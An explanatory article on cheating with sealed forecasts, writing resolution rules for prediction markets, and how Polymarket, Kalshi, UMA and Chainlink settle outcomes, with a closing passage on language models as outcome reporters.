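Disputes over forecasts can be anticipated, so a forecaster can prepare for every outcome. Ten yes-or-no events, for example, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of results. She can write out all 1,024, give each its own salt and timestamp them for free with OpenTimestamps. After the last event, she reveals only the set that matches every result, with a valid proof that it existed before the first event. The other 1,023 stay hidden because their commitments look like random characters and OpenTimestamps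 keeps no public list of who submitted what. SHA-256 doesn't prevent this, because she never needs two texts with the same hash.

A cheat can seal many sets of forecasts for the same ten events and later reveal only the one that proved right. If the events have favourites, she needs far fewer than all 1,024 possible sets to have a good chance of success. Suppose each favourite has an 80% chance of winning, independently of the others. If she seals the set in which every favourite wins, the ten sets with one upset and the 45 sets with two, she has a 68% chance of holding a perfect set. An honest expert who seals one set and is right 80% of the time gets all ten right only about 11% of the time. So when a stranger gets ten out of ten and nobody knows how many sets the stranger sealed, the result is better evidence of cheating than of expertise.

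shabda, in *Predic-tweet*, a proposed tool for hashed predictions on Twitter, compares the trick to p-hacking, in which researchers run many analyses and report the one that worked.

A hoax at the 2014 football World Cup did the same thing in plain text. Germany beat Argentina 1–0 in the final, with a goal by Mario Götze in extra time. A Twitter account called @FifNdhs had posted before the match that Germany would win 1–0, that it would win in extra time, that Götze would score and that there would be a goal in the second half of extra time. The account offered this as proof that FIFA, the sport's governing body, was corrupt. Maloy (2014), in *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud*, explains that anyone could fake this by posting every possible outcome on a locked account, which strangers cannot see, then deleting the wrong guesses and unlocking the account. Somebody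 had taken a screenshot before the account deleted its wrong guesses. Global Voices' *How to Recognize Online Scams* (2016) describes much the same method, with this account as its example.

In *Multiple testing, evidence, and football*, the statistician Thomas Lumley (2014) pointed out that none of the four predictions was improbable on its own. He wrote that Twitter could prove someone had made a prediction, but couldn't rule out that the same person had also made a different one. He would have accepted the tweets as evidence if many people had shared them before the match, or if a single tweet had predicted something extremely unlikely, such as Germany's 7–1 win over Brazil in the semi-final.

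Lumley asked for a single tweet, which makes a hoax harder. Suppose there were ten plausible scores, twenty plausible scorers and four periods in which the winning goal might come. A hoaxer who tweets about each separately needs 10 + 20 + 4 = 34 tweets to be sure of a correct one of each kind, but one who has to put all three into the same tweet needs 10 × 20 × 4 = 800.

A blockchain would have prevented the account from deleting its wrong guesses. If the account had posted its guesses there in readable form, people could still see the wrong ones along with the right ones. Hashes of the guesses would also have remained on the blockchain, but nobody could have read the wrong guesses from them.

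### Forecasts that nobody reveals

Even someone who makes only one commitment can choose whether to open it. On 28 January 2011, Quirrell posted the hash of a prediction in *A Sealed Prediction* on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning, and promised to write about the subject later. Nearly eight years later, a commenter noted that Quirrell had still not revealed the text. The writer of another comment said they had seen many hashed predictions but never a revealed one, and that a successful reveal would impress them about as much as a lottery win, given all the losing tickets.

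Outsiders cannot tell whether Quirrell was wrong, lost the text or is still waiting, so a forecaster who stays silent after a mistake loses little reputation. If Ruth seals twenty forecasts and opens only the eight that turned out well, she looks like a much better forecaster than she is.

The simplest solution is to have everyone reveal their forecasts before the event. Ruth and Omar want secrecy only so that neither can copy or undercut the other, so they no longer need it once both have committed. They could seal their forecasts by noon on the day before the election and reveal them that evening. Ruth would then have to choose which forecast to open without knowing the result, so sealing a second one would gain her nothing. The gap should be short, because if news broke that afternoon, she might refuse to open a forecast that now looked bad.

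Some people need to keep a forecast secret until after the event, perhaps because revealing it early would influence what happens. George's site encrypts each claim and publishes it automatically on a date the user chose at the start, so the user cannot decide later whether to reveal it. Users cannot delete claims, a rule George introduced to stop people from making many similar ones and removing the failures. Each claim also has a public "premise", a teaser about its subject, which gives readers some idea of how many claims a user has sealed on one topic.

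In return, users have to trust George, the only person who can decrypt claims early. George didn't use a blockchain because it would add cost and delay and might make the site look like a "crypto app". Users who want a date that doesn't depend on George could timestamp the hash themselves with OpenTimestamps.

### Deposits, identities and a public count

A smart contract can require a deposit with each commitment and return it only when the forecaster reveals. With a $10 deposit, the forecaster who sealed 56 sets would forfeit $550 to keep the 55 failures hidden. That would deter most club members, but a tipster who sold subscriptions on the strength of a perfect record might think it worth paying. Hiding a single embarrassing forecast would cost only $10. A larger deposit deters more people from hiding failures, but it also discourages honest entrants, and anyone who loses a salt forfeits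 more. The organiser can also give any unrevealed forecast the worst possible score, which affects honest forecasters only if they fail to reveal.

That rule works only if a forecaster cannot enter under several names. Signing keys are free, and software can generate a thousand of them in moments, so using one key per forecast does not show how many people are involved. Dana could solve this in the club because she knows everyone. An online contest would have to check passports or something similar, so everybody would again have to trust an organiser, who would also hold their personal documents. Identity checks would not stop 56 friends from sealing one set each and then promoting whichever set was perfect.

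A public count of all commitments helps with this last case. If the contest accepts only entries in one contract, or publishes the full list of hashes before the first event, everyone knows how many forecasts were submitted. Even without cheating, this number affects how much a good score means. If 1,024 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets everything right. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence of skill in a contest of that size, but it would be hard to attribute to luck if there were only five entrants. The count does not include forecasts that entrants sealed outside the contest.

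A contest should also fix its questions beforehand and require an answer to each. Otherwise forecasters can seal predictions on hundreds of subjects and later mention only the ones that went well. A common list makes their records comparable, but it excludes unusual predictions that nobody thought to ask about. The list needs sealing as well, because Ruth's line identifies its question only as "Q1". If Dana reworded question 1 after the deadline, she could change what Ruth had predicted without changing the hash. Replacing "Q1" with a hash of the question's full text would tie the forecast to its exact wording.

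## Writing the question and choosing its source

A hash of question 1 stops Dana from rewording it, but if the text is only "Will Hale win?", Ruth and Omar could still disagree about what it means after a recount or a court ruling. They need resolution rules, which are text fixed in advance that defines what counts as each answer.

### The parts of a question

A usable question covers:

- the event, and the threshold it must reach
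- the place
- the start and end of the period, with a time zone
- the resolution source, which is the website, document, sensor or person whose evidence decides the answer
- a fallback source
- what happens if the source is late or silent
- an answer for when nobody can determine what happened

With an invented city and dates, Ruth and Omar's question might become:

1. The answer is "Yes" if the city clerk of Brookfield certifies Hale as the winner of the election for mayor of 2 November 2027, after any recount or run-off. It is "No" if the clerk certifies somebody else, for whatever reason.
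2. The certificate must carry a date from 3 November 2027 to 31 January 2028, in New York time.
3. The source is the certificate on the clerk's website. Announcements by news organisations or candidates do not count.
4. If the website shows no certificate by noon on 7 February 2028, the source is the copy at the state's election office.
5. If neither office has produced a certificate with a date in that period by noon on 21 February 2028, the answer is "cannot be determined", and Ruth and Omar each take back $50.
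6. Once a certificate is public, later court rulings do not change the answer.

The clerk has until 31 January to issue the certificate, and everyone has three more weeks to find it. If the rules set only one deadline, people can argue over an event that happened before it but was discovered afterwards.

If the question fails, Ruth and Omar can take their money back, but traders in a prediction market cannot, because they bought their shares from different people at different prices. A market can instead pay $0.50 on every share, but then anyone who bought at $0.10 makes $0.40 a share and has a reason to spread confusion.

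Polymarket's users can propose questions, but the company decides which ones to open. A proposal needs a title, a resolution source and evidence that people want to trade (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025, *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*). Rahman and colleagues found that writers learn to avoid bad wording by trial and error, and that they copy stock phrases, such as "consensus of credible reporting", from one market to the next. They ask whether writers could put rules, including ranked sources and a default answer, into a form that a program could check for gaps. Nobody has yet done this for the large markets, where some gaps have cost a lot of money.

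### A suit and a permanent peace

In 2025, a Polymarket question asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He appeared at a NATO summit in a jacket and matching trousers. The jacket was single-breasted, with patch pockets on the chest. The BBC and the *New York Post* were among the outlets that called the outfit a suit, according to *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, an a16z crypto essay by the political economist Andrew Hall. The market first resolved to "Yes" on 1 July, but it ended as "No" after nine days, several disputes and a vote by holders of UMA's token.

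The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* put total trading at $242 million. Trading volume counts a share every time it changes hands, so the sum that depended on the answer was smaller. More than 57% of the trading took place in the last six days, after the market should have settled. By then, traders had nothing more to learn about Zelensky's clothes and were betting on how the oracle would rule. Hall points out that, in general, unreliable resolution makes a price mix two forecasts, one about the event and one about the ruling. Anyone who reads the July prices as the probability of a suit will be misled.

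The losing side had a good case. A menswear expert told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, though most people would not think of it as one. Supporters of "No" could point out that UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. But a past ruling doesn't work as well as a definition, because a new trader may never have heard of it. A one-sentence definition would have been enough, such as "a jacket and trousers of the same cloth count as a suit, whatever their cut". Polymarket seems to have learned from this. Rahman and colleagues mention that a later market, on whether Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin would hug, had a paragraph in its rules defining a hug.

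A definition can still leave room for argument, as it did when traders bet on whether the United States and Iran would reach a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June 2026. The agreement had to state that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or otherwise clearly signal a "lasting end to hostilities", according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* adds that explicitly temporary agreements did not count. The deal also needed either an official signing or unequivocal public confirmation by both governments, and statements of progress were not enough.

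On 14 June, Pakistan's prime minister announced that the United States and Iran had agreed to end the war, and Trump confirmed it the same day. Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, dates the signatures to 17 June, two days after the deadline, and the breakdown of the ceasefire to about two weeks later. Axios' *READ* (2026) gives a transcript of the memorandum as an American official read it aloud to reporters. In the memorandum's first paragraph, the two sides declare, "by signing this MOU", the "immediate and permanent termination of military operations". The memorandum also gives them 60 days, which they can extend, to negotiate a "final deal" that will confirm the termination.

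The market resolved to "Yes". CTech put trading at $177 million on the 15 June deadline and $479 million across all the deadlines.

Traders who had bought "No" argued that the deal was only interim. This is their weaker argument, because the rules concerned what the agreement stated, not whether the peace would last, and the memorandum does contain the word "permanent". Neither Trump's remark on 17 June that he might go back to "shooting at them" nor the later fighting changed the text or the rules.

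"No" holders had a better argument about the date. The declaration takes effect "by signing", and nobody had signed by 15 June. But the rules also accepted public confirmation by both governments, and "Yes" supporters could cite Trump's statement and one from Iran's Supreme National Security Council. So the $177 million market depended on whether announcing a finished but unsigned text confirms a deal or only reports progress towards one. The rules should have included a sentence such as "an agreement counts from the date of the later signature", or one that expressly accepted unsigned agreements. With a later deadline, "No" holders would have had only their weaker argument.

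### Late news

Strategy, formerly called MicroStrategy, owns more Bitcoin than any other company. Polymarket runs a series of questions on whether Strategy will sell any by a given date. Orrery's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by June 30, 2026?* reproduces the rules of one contract in the series. The answer is "Yes" if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on the date in the title. The main sources are information from the company and blockchain data, though credible reporting also counts.

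Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May 2026 for about $2.5 million, an average of $77,135 each. It disclosed the sale on 1 June in an 8-K, the form American companies use to report significant events. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) describes the dispute over the Polymarket contract that expired on 31 May. Polymarket posted a bulletin saying that confirmation outside the market's timeframe "does not qualify", and UMA's vote ended in "No". The Defiant put trading on the contract at more than $60 million. The crypto investment firm Galaxy put it at $301 million, but that figure may cover the whole series of contracts.

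The losing side had a stronger argument here than in any of the other cases. The question was whether Strategy had sold by the deadline, and it had. The rules did not require anyone to confirm the sale by then. "Yes" looked so obvious to many observers that BeInCrypto's *MicroStrategy Sells Bitcoin For the First Time Since 2022* (2026) credited one trader with a $200,000 win that did not happen. Polymarket had also distinguished a sale from an announcement in its rules for an earlier combined question, which listed separately whether the company "sells any Bitcoin" and whether it would "announce" holding at least 750,000.

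It makes sense to limit when evidence can arrive, because otherwise a sale discovered years later could overturn a "No". But if the evidence has the same deadline as the event, a sale on the last evening will almost never count, because companies take days to file. A better rule would be "a sale by the deadline counts if Strategy discloses it within 14 days". The same sale resolved the contracts for 30 June and 31 December to "Yes" without dispute, because both the sale and the filing came before those deadlines.

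The bulletin caused another problem. Rahman and colleagues warn that a clarification can change a market after people have bought their shares and put traders who don't see it at a disadvantage. An exchange can help those traders by announcing each clarification in advance, always publishing at the same hour, and first cancelling open offers in its order book so that nobody trades at a price set before the clarification. These steps don't help people who bought shares under the old wording.

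Hall's essay describes a market on when the American government shutdown of 2025 would end. Under its rules, the end date was the day the website of the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that manages federal staff, showed the shutdown as over. Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website did not change until the 13th, so people who had bet on the 12th lost.

Their complaint was fair, but their case was weak because they could have read beforehand that the website would determine the outcome, and the website was clear. The mistake was presenting a question about a web page as one about the shutdown. A clause that used the date of the president's signature if the website was late would have avoided this.

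A question's deadline needs a time zone as well as a date. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026) describes a market with more than $115 million of trading on whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February 2026. On 3 March, Polymarket had still paid neither side, because traders disagreed about the timeline of the attack. Iran's clocks are eight and a half hours ahead of New York's in winter, so 28 February in New York lasts until 8:30 a.m. on 1 March in Tehran. Rules for such an event should also make clear whether the death or the announcement counts.

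### Two winners, or no agreed winner

A question can also fail because its list of answers doesn't fit what happened. FIDE, the governing body of chess, declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners at the 2024 World Blitz Championship. Saguillo and colleagues note that only one player could be marked as the winner on Polymarket.

Polymarket could not pay both sets of backers in full. In such a market, each player has a "Yes" share and a "No" share. A trader with "No" shares on two players can swap them for $1 and a "Yes" share on every other player. This is normally a fair swap, because at most one of the two players can win, so at least one of the "No" shares will pay $1. If both players win, the two "No" shares are worth nothing, and Polymarket has given away $1 that it needs to pay other traders.

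A tie clause solves this. If each winner's "Yes" share pays $0.50, so does each winner's "No" share. The two "No" shares are then worth $1 together, the same as what the trader received in the swap. Without such a clause, the backers who lost had as good a case as those who won.

Rahman and colleagues found the same gap in other markets. The question in one market referred to "the" person of the year, but *Time* magazine's Person of the Year for 2022 was both Zelensky and "the spirit of Ukraine". At the 2014 Super Bowl, people had bet on the colour of the sports drink that players would pour over the winning coach, but the players drenched him twice, in different colours. A writer who uses words such as "first", "main" or "the" should ask what happens if there are two.

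The right answer may also be missing from the list. In October 2024, Polymarket ran a market, which attracted $44 million of trading, on whom an HBO documentary would identify as Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin. The market listed fifteen names and an "other/multiple" option. The film named Peter Todd, the developer behind OpenTimestamps, who was not among the original fifteen. Without the "other" option, every trader's shares could have been worthless if they paid only on listed answers.

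Sometimes the listed answers cover every possible outcome, but nobody can establish which is true. After Venezuela's presidential election of 2024, the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while international media and election monitors said his opponent had received more votes. Traders had put more than $6 million into Polymarket's market on the election, and they disagreed about whether official information or a consensus of credible reporting should decide it. Both are reasonable sources, but the rules needed to rank them, because the ranking determines whether the market forecasts what the government will announce or what reporters will conclude.

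Ranking would not have helped with a 2025 market on whether an American strike had destroyed Iran's nuclear site at Fordow, because the two governments gave different accounts and no neutral party could visit. Rahman and colleagues suggest either adding an "unverified" answer to questions like this or not asking them.

### Edited maps and pushed prices

Even well-written rules can produce a false answer if someone tampers with the source. In 2025, a market on territory in the war in Ukraine relied on one online map. Hall reports that someone allegedly edited the map to change the outcome. A ledger would have recorded the false answer like any other. The rules could have made such an attack harder by requiring the map to show the same control for several days, or by requiring a second map to agree.

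Traders can also change the event itself. Polymarket runs a contract that pays $1 per share if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Suppose Omar holds 50,000 "up" shares, and with ten seconds left the price is $5 below where it started. If he buys enough Bitcoin to raise the price by $10, his shares pay $50,000 instead of nothing. He can sell the Bitcoin soon afterwards, losing the trading fees and whatever the price falls back by.

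In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), Dai, Jia and Yu looked for signs of this by comparing trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after Polymarket launched the contract on 12 February 2026. The contract settled on a price from Chainlink, an oracle network that averages several exchanges, but Binance's price would have given the same result about 85% of the time. In the median window, people traded about 105,000 of the one-dollar contracts on Polymarket, while trading on Binance came to $3.15 million.

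After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of a window rose by about 50%. The rise was 3.9 times as large in the roughly 6% of windows where the odds were close to even and a small push to the price was most likely to decide the result. Within ten seconds, about a quarter of the price movement in these windows had reversed, compared with a tenth in the others. If traders had been responding to news, the price should have stayed at its new level.

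The researchers then classed the tenth of windows with the most lopsided final trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. When the market had given one side at least a 90% chance just before the close and the late trading went against it, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. The researchers also identified 821 of about 243,000 wallets as likely manipulators. These wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows over two months and broke even in the rest, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated windows.

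These last figures are weaker evidence of intent than they seem. A large burst of trading will overturn some results whatever the reason. The researchers also chose the wallets by their profits, so some owners may only have been lucky.

Late buying could also be innocent hedging, since someone who has sold many "up" shares might buy Bitcoin to limit the loss if the price rises. Dai and colleagues reply that such a trader would build up a position during the window, not in one burst at the end. The trader also has little to protect against once the result is nearly certain, yet late trading overturned a third of those results too.

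A comparison with Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts is more persuasive. They settled by the same rule, but trading on Binance rose by only about 7% in the final moments before they closed, with no detectable effect on the price. A longer window gives ordinary trading more time to move the price away from its starting level, so a late push is less likely to change the outcome.

The first version of the study appeared on 30 June. On 7 August, Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, and from 14 August the average covered the last 60 seconds. Raising the price by $60 for the final ten seconds now raises the average by only $10. The bursts of trading largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes no longer changed results more often than in normal windows.

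The same method picked out 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows during the 79 days before the switch. Over the next 79 days they made $8,000. Any group chosen for its past winnings will tend to do worse later, but that would not explain why the bursts on Binance stopped.

Chainlink reported the prices people were paying for Bitcoin, and the ledger recorded the report correctly, so even a perfect audit of the outcome record would have found no errors. Changing the resolution rules fixed the problem.

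### Questions about the blockchain itself

A contract can settle some questions without an outside reporter. If Ruth bets Omar that a certain Ethereum address will hold at least 100 ETH at a certain block, a contract on Ethereum can look up the balance itself, provided somebody triggers it at the right moment. The result doesn't depend on a website that might be late or a map that somebody might edit. But even a question this precise can be easy to manipulate. If the address holds 99 ETH just before the deadline, Ruth can send it one more, because anybody can send ETH to any address.

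The ledger records only part of what most people want to know. Days before Strategy's filing, observers saw bitcoins move from its wallets to Coinbase Prime, a trading and storage service for institutions. This suggested a sale but did not prove one, since a company may move coins there only to store them, and an exchange can record a sale in its own books without any entry on the blockchain. Whether a given address belongs to Strategy is also a fact about the outside world that the ledger does not record.

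Because block times are imprecise, the rules should specify a block number instead of a time such as "midnight", although nobody knows beforehand exactly when that block will appear. The rules should also identify which chain counts if the blockchain splits, as Ethereum did in 2016.

A contract may even rely on the thing it is about. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a bet that the dollar token USDC will lose all its value, on a platform that pays in USDC, so the winners would receive worthless tokens.

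### Choosing a source

The best source records the event in question. For the end of a shutdown, the signed law is better than a web page updated afterwards. For an election, a certificate is better than a television network's projection, but it arrives later, and traders must leave their money in the contract until then. Ruth and Omar could reasonably accept a projection for a quick $100 bet if they wrote that into the rules.

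A source should also be hard for the people with the most money at stake to influence. A page that one employee can edit is a poor choice for a large market, even if it has been accurate, because nobody previously had a reason to corrupt it. A certified election result is safer because it depends on many local counts, which observers can check and which are a crime to falsify. When a question depends on a price, the rules should average it across several exchanges and over a period long enough to make the average expensive to move, since averaging across exchanges alone did not protect the five-minute contract.

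A single named source gives a clear answer, but it also gives an attacker a single target, so Hall recommends several varied sources. A loose "consensus of credible reporting" is harder to fake, but people may dispute which reports are credible and how many make a consensus. A ranked list is usually the better compromise, where the first source decides and the second is used only if the first fails to report by a fixed time. When several independent sources publish the same kind of number, the rules can use the median, as price oracles can.

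It also helps if the source keeps dated copies of what it publishes. If it doesn't, several people on both sides of the bet can save the page at the deadline and timestamp their copies. One person's copy could be fake, even with a timestamp, but matching copies from people with opposite interests are much better evidence.

Before taking anyone's money, Dana can test the draft rules on past events. She could give the rules and the records of the last five mayoral elections to two people with no stake, and ask each to decide the winners separately. If they disagree about any of the five, the rules need more work.

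## Reporting the outcome to the ledger

Under the rules, the clerk's certificate decides Ruth and Omar's bet, but their contract pays nobody until the result is on the ledger. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides this step into obtaining an answer and checking it. A company's staff can do both, and so can a program that combines data feeds. A cryptographic proof can do part of the checking by showing where an answer came from. In a system of bonded reports, one person supplies the answer and everyone else has a short time to object.

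### A company decides

Kalshi's own employees decide the outcomes of its markets. They look up the official source named in the rules, such as a government statistic or a league's results, and enter the outcome, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026). An Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases.

Traders have to trust Kalshi, which could misread a rule or favour one side. But the company answers to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American regulator of such contracts, and a trader with a complaint knows whom to pursue.

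Having a person report the outcome suits almost any question, because a person can telephone the clerk, wait for a recount or ask what the writer of an unclear rule meant. But this method is laborious. Liu and colleagues point out that an operator's staff have to deal with every market, including thousands of matches whose results nobody doubts.

### Combining data feeds

Chainlink, the network that supplies prices for Polymarket's five-minute contracts, replaces the employee with a group of computers. A typical price report takes four steps:

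1. Several independent operators each run a program that collects the price of bitcoin from data companies.
2. Each program signs the price it found.
3. The programs exchange their signed prices and bundle them into one report, which costs less than recording each price separately.
4. A contract checks that enough operators have signed, then records the median.

Suppose five operators report $64,010, $64,020, $64,030, $64,040 and $90,000. The average is $69,220, but the median is $64,030, so the false report barely affects the median. The median stays within the range of the honest reports even if two of the five operators lie, but three liars could set it to any value. Users therefore have to trust that most operators are honest and that they don't all rely on the same faulty data company.

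Polymarket settles its "up or down" markets from such a feed, so nobody proposes an outcome or can challenge it. Such feeds work well for prices, temperatures and sports scores, which data companies publish in a fixed format. A feed could also copy the vote totals in Hale's election, but the totals would not show whether a court had ordered a recount.

### Proving what a website showed

Suppose Omar opens the certificate on the clerk's website and wants to prove to a contract what it says. A screenshot is easy to fake. The encrypted connection that browsers mark with a padlock doesn't prove it either, because Omar's browser and the website agree on secret keys, and both use the same keys to mark their messages as genuine. Omar knows the page came from the clerk because he knows he didn't write it himself, but Ruth can't be sure, since Omar had the keys he needed to forge it.

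*Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns* (Pasdar, Dong and Lee, 2021) divides the solutions into hardware-based and software-based ones. Town Crier, a hardware-based solution that Fan Zhang and colleagues presented in 2016, runs on a processor with a sealed area that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter. A program in that area connects to the website, reads the page and signs what it found with a key that never leaves the area. The chip also signs a description of the program, so Ruth can check that it is the right one. She still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and in 2018 researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract secret keys from Intel's chips of this type.

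DECO, a 2020 design by some of the same researchers, needs no special chip. Omar connects to the website together with a second party, the verifier, and each holds only part of the key that marks messages as genuine. Omar must commit to the website's encrypted reply before the verifier gives him the missing part, so he cannot forge a reply. He can then prove one fact from the page, such as the winner's name, and keep the rest private. Some newer systems, often called "zkTLS", split the key similarly, while others pass the traffic through the verifier's computer. All of these need a verifier who will not conspire with Omar. A smart contract can't be the verifier, because anyone can read what it stores.

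A web proof shows where a text came from, but the text may still be false. If the clerk types the wrong name or a hacker changes it, Omar can still produce a valid proof that the website showed that name. The person who allegedly edited the map of Ukraine could have supplied a valid proof of the edited version. A reporter can also choose a convenient time to read the page. If the clerk's website mistakenly showed Hale as the winner for ten minutes, Ruth could submit a proof from that time, so the rules should fix the time of the reading. Web proofs are most useful when everyone accepts the named page and worries only that the reporter might lie about what it showed.

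### A report with a $750 bond

UMA's optimistic oracle, which settles most other Polymarket questions, accepts any answer that nobody challenges in time. A reporter puts up a bond, a deposit they lose if their answer is wrong. Polymarket usually asks for $750 and allows two hours for challenges. Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle*, part of a community handbook, puts the reward for an unchallenged report at $2.

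Suppose Polymarket has a market on Hale's election that accepts reports from anyone, and the clerk certifies Hale's defeat on 20 November 2027.

1. At noon the next day, Omar deposits $750 and reports "No".
2. Until 2 p.m., anyone who disagrees can deposit $750 and challenge him.
3. Nobody does, so "No" becomes the recorded outcome and Omar gets back $752.
4. Holders of "No" shares collect $1 for each.

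At no point did the contract check the certificate. All it registered was a report, a deposit and the passing of two hours.

Omar would need 375 rewards of $2 to make up for one lost bond, so reporting for the reward alone pays only if he is right more than 99.7% of the time. Traders with money in the market have a better reason to report, because winning shares pay out only after somebody reports the outcome.

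Suppose instead that Omar reports "No" on 9 November, when the clerk has published only a provisional count. At 12:40, Ruth deposits $750 and challenges him. The oracle opens a second round, and somebody has to report again with a new bond. If that report goes unchallenged for two hours, it decides the market. If somebody challenges it too, UMA's token holders vote on the outcome. They have 24 to 48 hours for debate and about 48 hours to vote, and Polymarket says the whole process takes four to six days.

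Omar's first report also goes to the token holders. OpenZeppelin, which audited the latest version of the oracle's code in July 2026, explains that the market is settled by the newer round, not by their vote on this first dispute. Their vote still determines who gets the $1,500 that Omar and Ruth deposited. If the voters agree that Omar was too early, he loses his $750. Under UMA's usual split, Ruth would get back her bond and half of his, a total of $1,125. She risks $750 to gain $375, so challenging makes financial sense only if she has at least a two-thirds chance of winning.

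With a second round, one mistaken report or frivolous challenge need not hold up everyone's money for days. This suits the most common kind of dispute, which is about timing. Liu and colleagues collected 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found that 54% ended in "too early", 25% in "yes", 19% in "no" and 2% in "unknown".

A single report can also settle several bets. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the UMA Sports Oracle Smart Contracts* (2025) examined a contract in which somebody reports the final score of a game once, and the contract works out who won, by how much, and whether the total points were above a given line. This saves a lot of reporting, but one wrong score would settle all those bets wrongly.

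### When silence is weak evidence

An optimistic oracle accepts a report if nobody disputes it, because anyone who catches a false report can earn money by disputing it. If the truth is easy to check and plenty of people are watching, someone should dispute a false report, so two hours without a dispute are good evidence that the report is correct. The method also requires few votes, because undisputed reports need none and, by Kota's account, people dispute only about 1.5% of reports.

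The evidence is stronger when people catch more of the false reports. Suppose 10 of every 100 reports are false and nobody challenges a true one. If people challenge nine of the false reports, 91 reports go unchallenged and one of them is wrong, or about 1%. If people challenge only five, 95 go unchallenged and five are wrong, or more than 5%. The unchallenged reports would look the same on the ledger in both cases.

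Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process*, which describes a wrongly resolved Astros–Dodgers baseball market, notes that the system relies on someone being available to dispute an error. In a small market at three in the morning, perhaps nobody is available. A trader with $40 at stake may notice the error but not want to risk $750 to dispute it. Someone who expects the token holders to vote the wrong way also has no reason to dispute it, however clear the facts are.

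A bug can also prevent people from disputing an answer. ChainSecurity found that UMA's contract accepted questions of up to 8,139 bytes, but that a challenge failed if the question was longer than 8,066 bytes. The challenge added data that pushed the text over a limit elsewhere in the system. Someone could therefore have created a question between those lengths and given a false answer that nobody could dispute. UMA and Polymarket have since fixed the problem.

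A fixed bond also deters false reports less as the market grows. Someone who stands to gain $10,000 from a false report, and to lose $750 if it is successfully challenged, should expect to profit unless the chance of a successful challenge is above 93%. Large markets need longer challenge windows, larger bonds or somebody whose job is to check every report. For an obscure question, it may be better to have a named person confirm the answer before any money moves.

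### Who controls Polymarket's managed version

Until 2025, anyone with $750 could report an outcome on Polymarket. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a "managed" version of UMA's oracle that one customer could adjust. Polymarket can now choose who may report and change a question's bond and challenge window before anyone reports. Under the proposal, replacing the oracle's code requires signatures from both Polymarket and Risk Labs, the organisation that develops UMA. OpenZeppelin (2025) audited the first version and assumed, among other things, that these managers would act in good faith.

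There was a strong case for restricting who could report outcomes. In the three months before the change was announced, the first approved reporters were right 99.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% for everyone else, according to Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist*. At the usual bond and reward, the approved reporters were therefore close to breaking even, while the others would have lost a lot of money if people had challenged all their mistakes.

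UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) compares August 2025, when anyone could report, with the first month of the approved list. Incorrect reports fell by 59% and disputes by 68%. The list grew from 37 addresses in September to 177 in November.

UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* currently requires an address to have made at least five reports on Polymarket or Predict.fun, another prediction market, over the past six months, and more than 95% of its reports to have been correct. Risk Labs updates the list every month and may depart from these criteria. Newcomers can qualify only by reporting on questions that don't use the list, and Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist* says that most questions use it. Polymarket's documentation still says that "anyone can propose a resolution", which is true only of questions that don't use the list.

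UMA's before-and-after figures don't adjust for differences in the mix of questions between the two months. Fewer disputes could also mean that people are checking less. Polymarket Guide's *What Changed?* warns that people may assume a report is correct because it comes from an approved address. An unchallenged false report presumably counts as correct in both UMA's statistics and the reporter's own record, so these figures could not reveal the problem.

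In the version that OpenZeppelin audited in July 2026, UMA's team opens each question on the oracle, and a question can be paused before anyone has reported an outcome. OpenZeppelin does not say who can pause it. In the sports contract, according to ChainSecurity, an administrator can pause a game and then settle it with any outcome.

In the audited version, a report that goes undisputed for two hours now becomes final only after an account with special permission, the "resolver", settles the question. The code sets no deadline for this. Polymarket's administrator or arbitrator can also enter a result directly if the oracle gets stuck.

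Traders would want somebody to have these powers if a bug made a false report impossible to challenge, as one could have in the sports contract. But the powers also make Polymarket more like Kalshi than people might expect from the word "decentralised". Anyone can still challenge a report, token holders still vote on disputes, and the ledger shows when an administrator intervenes. Polymarket and people close to UMA control most of the rest of the process, including who may report and when a result becomes final.

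### AI models as reporters

Software already writes many of these reports. Polymarket Guide summarises comments from one critic of the approved list, who said that most of its addresses were bots. A bot can copy football scores without judgement, but a language model can also read a question's rules and compare them with the news.

Kota tested whether several language models together could determine event outcomes better than one. The test used 1,189 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi markets that closed after the start of May 2025, and counted Kalshi's decisions as correct. A search engine found up to ten web pages for each question, none published later than a day after the resolution date. DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and an OpenAI model received the same pages, and each gave an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. The paper calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 Nano when describing the method but GPT-4o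 in the results tables.

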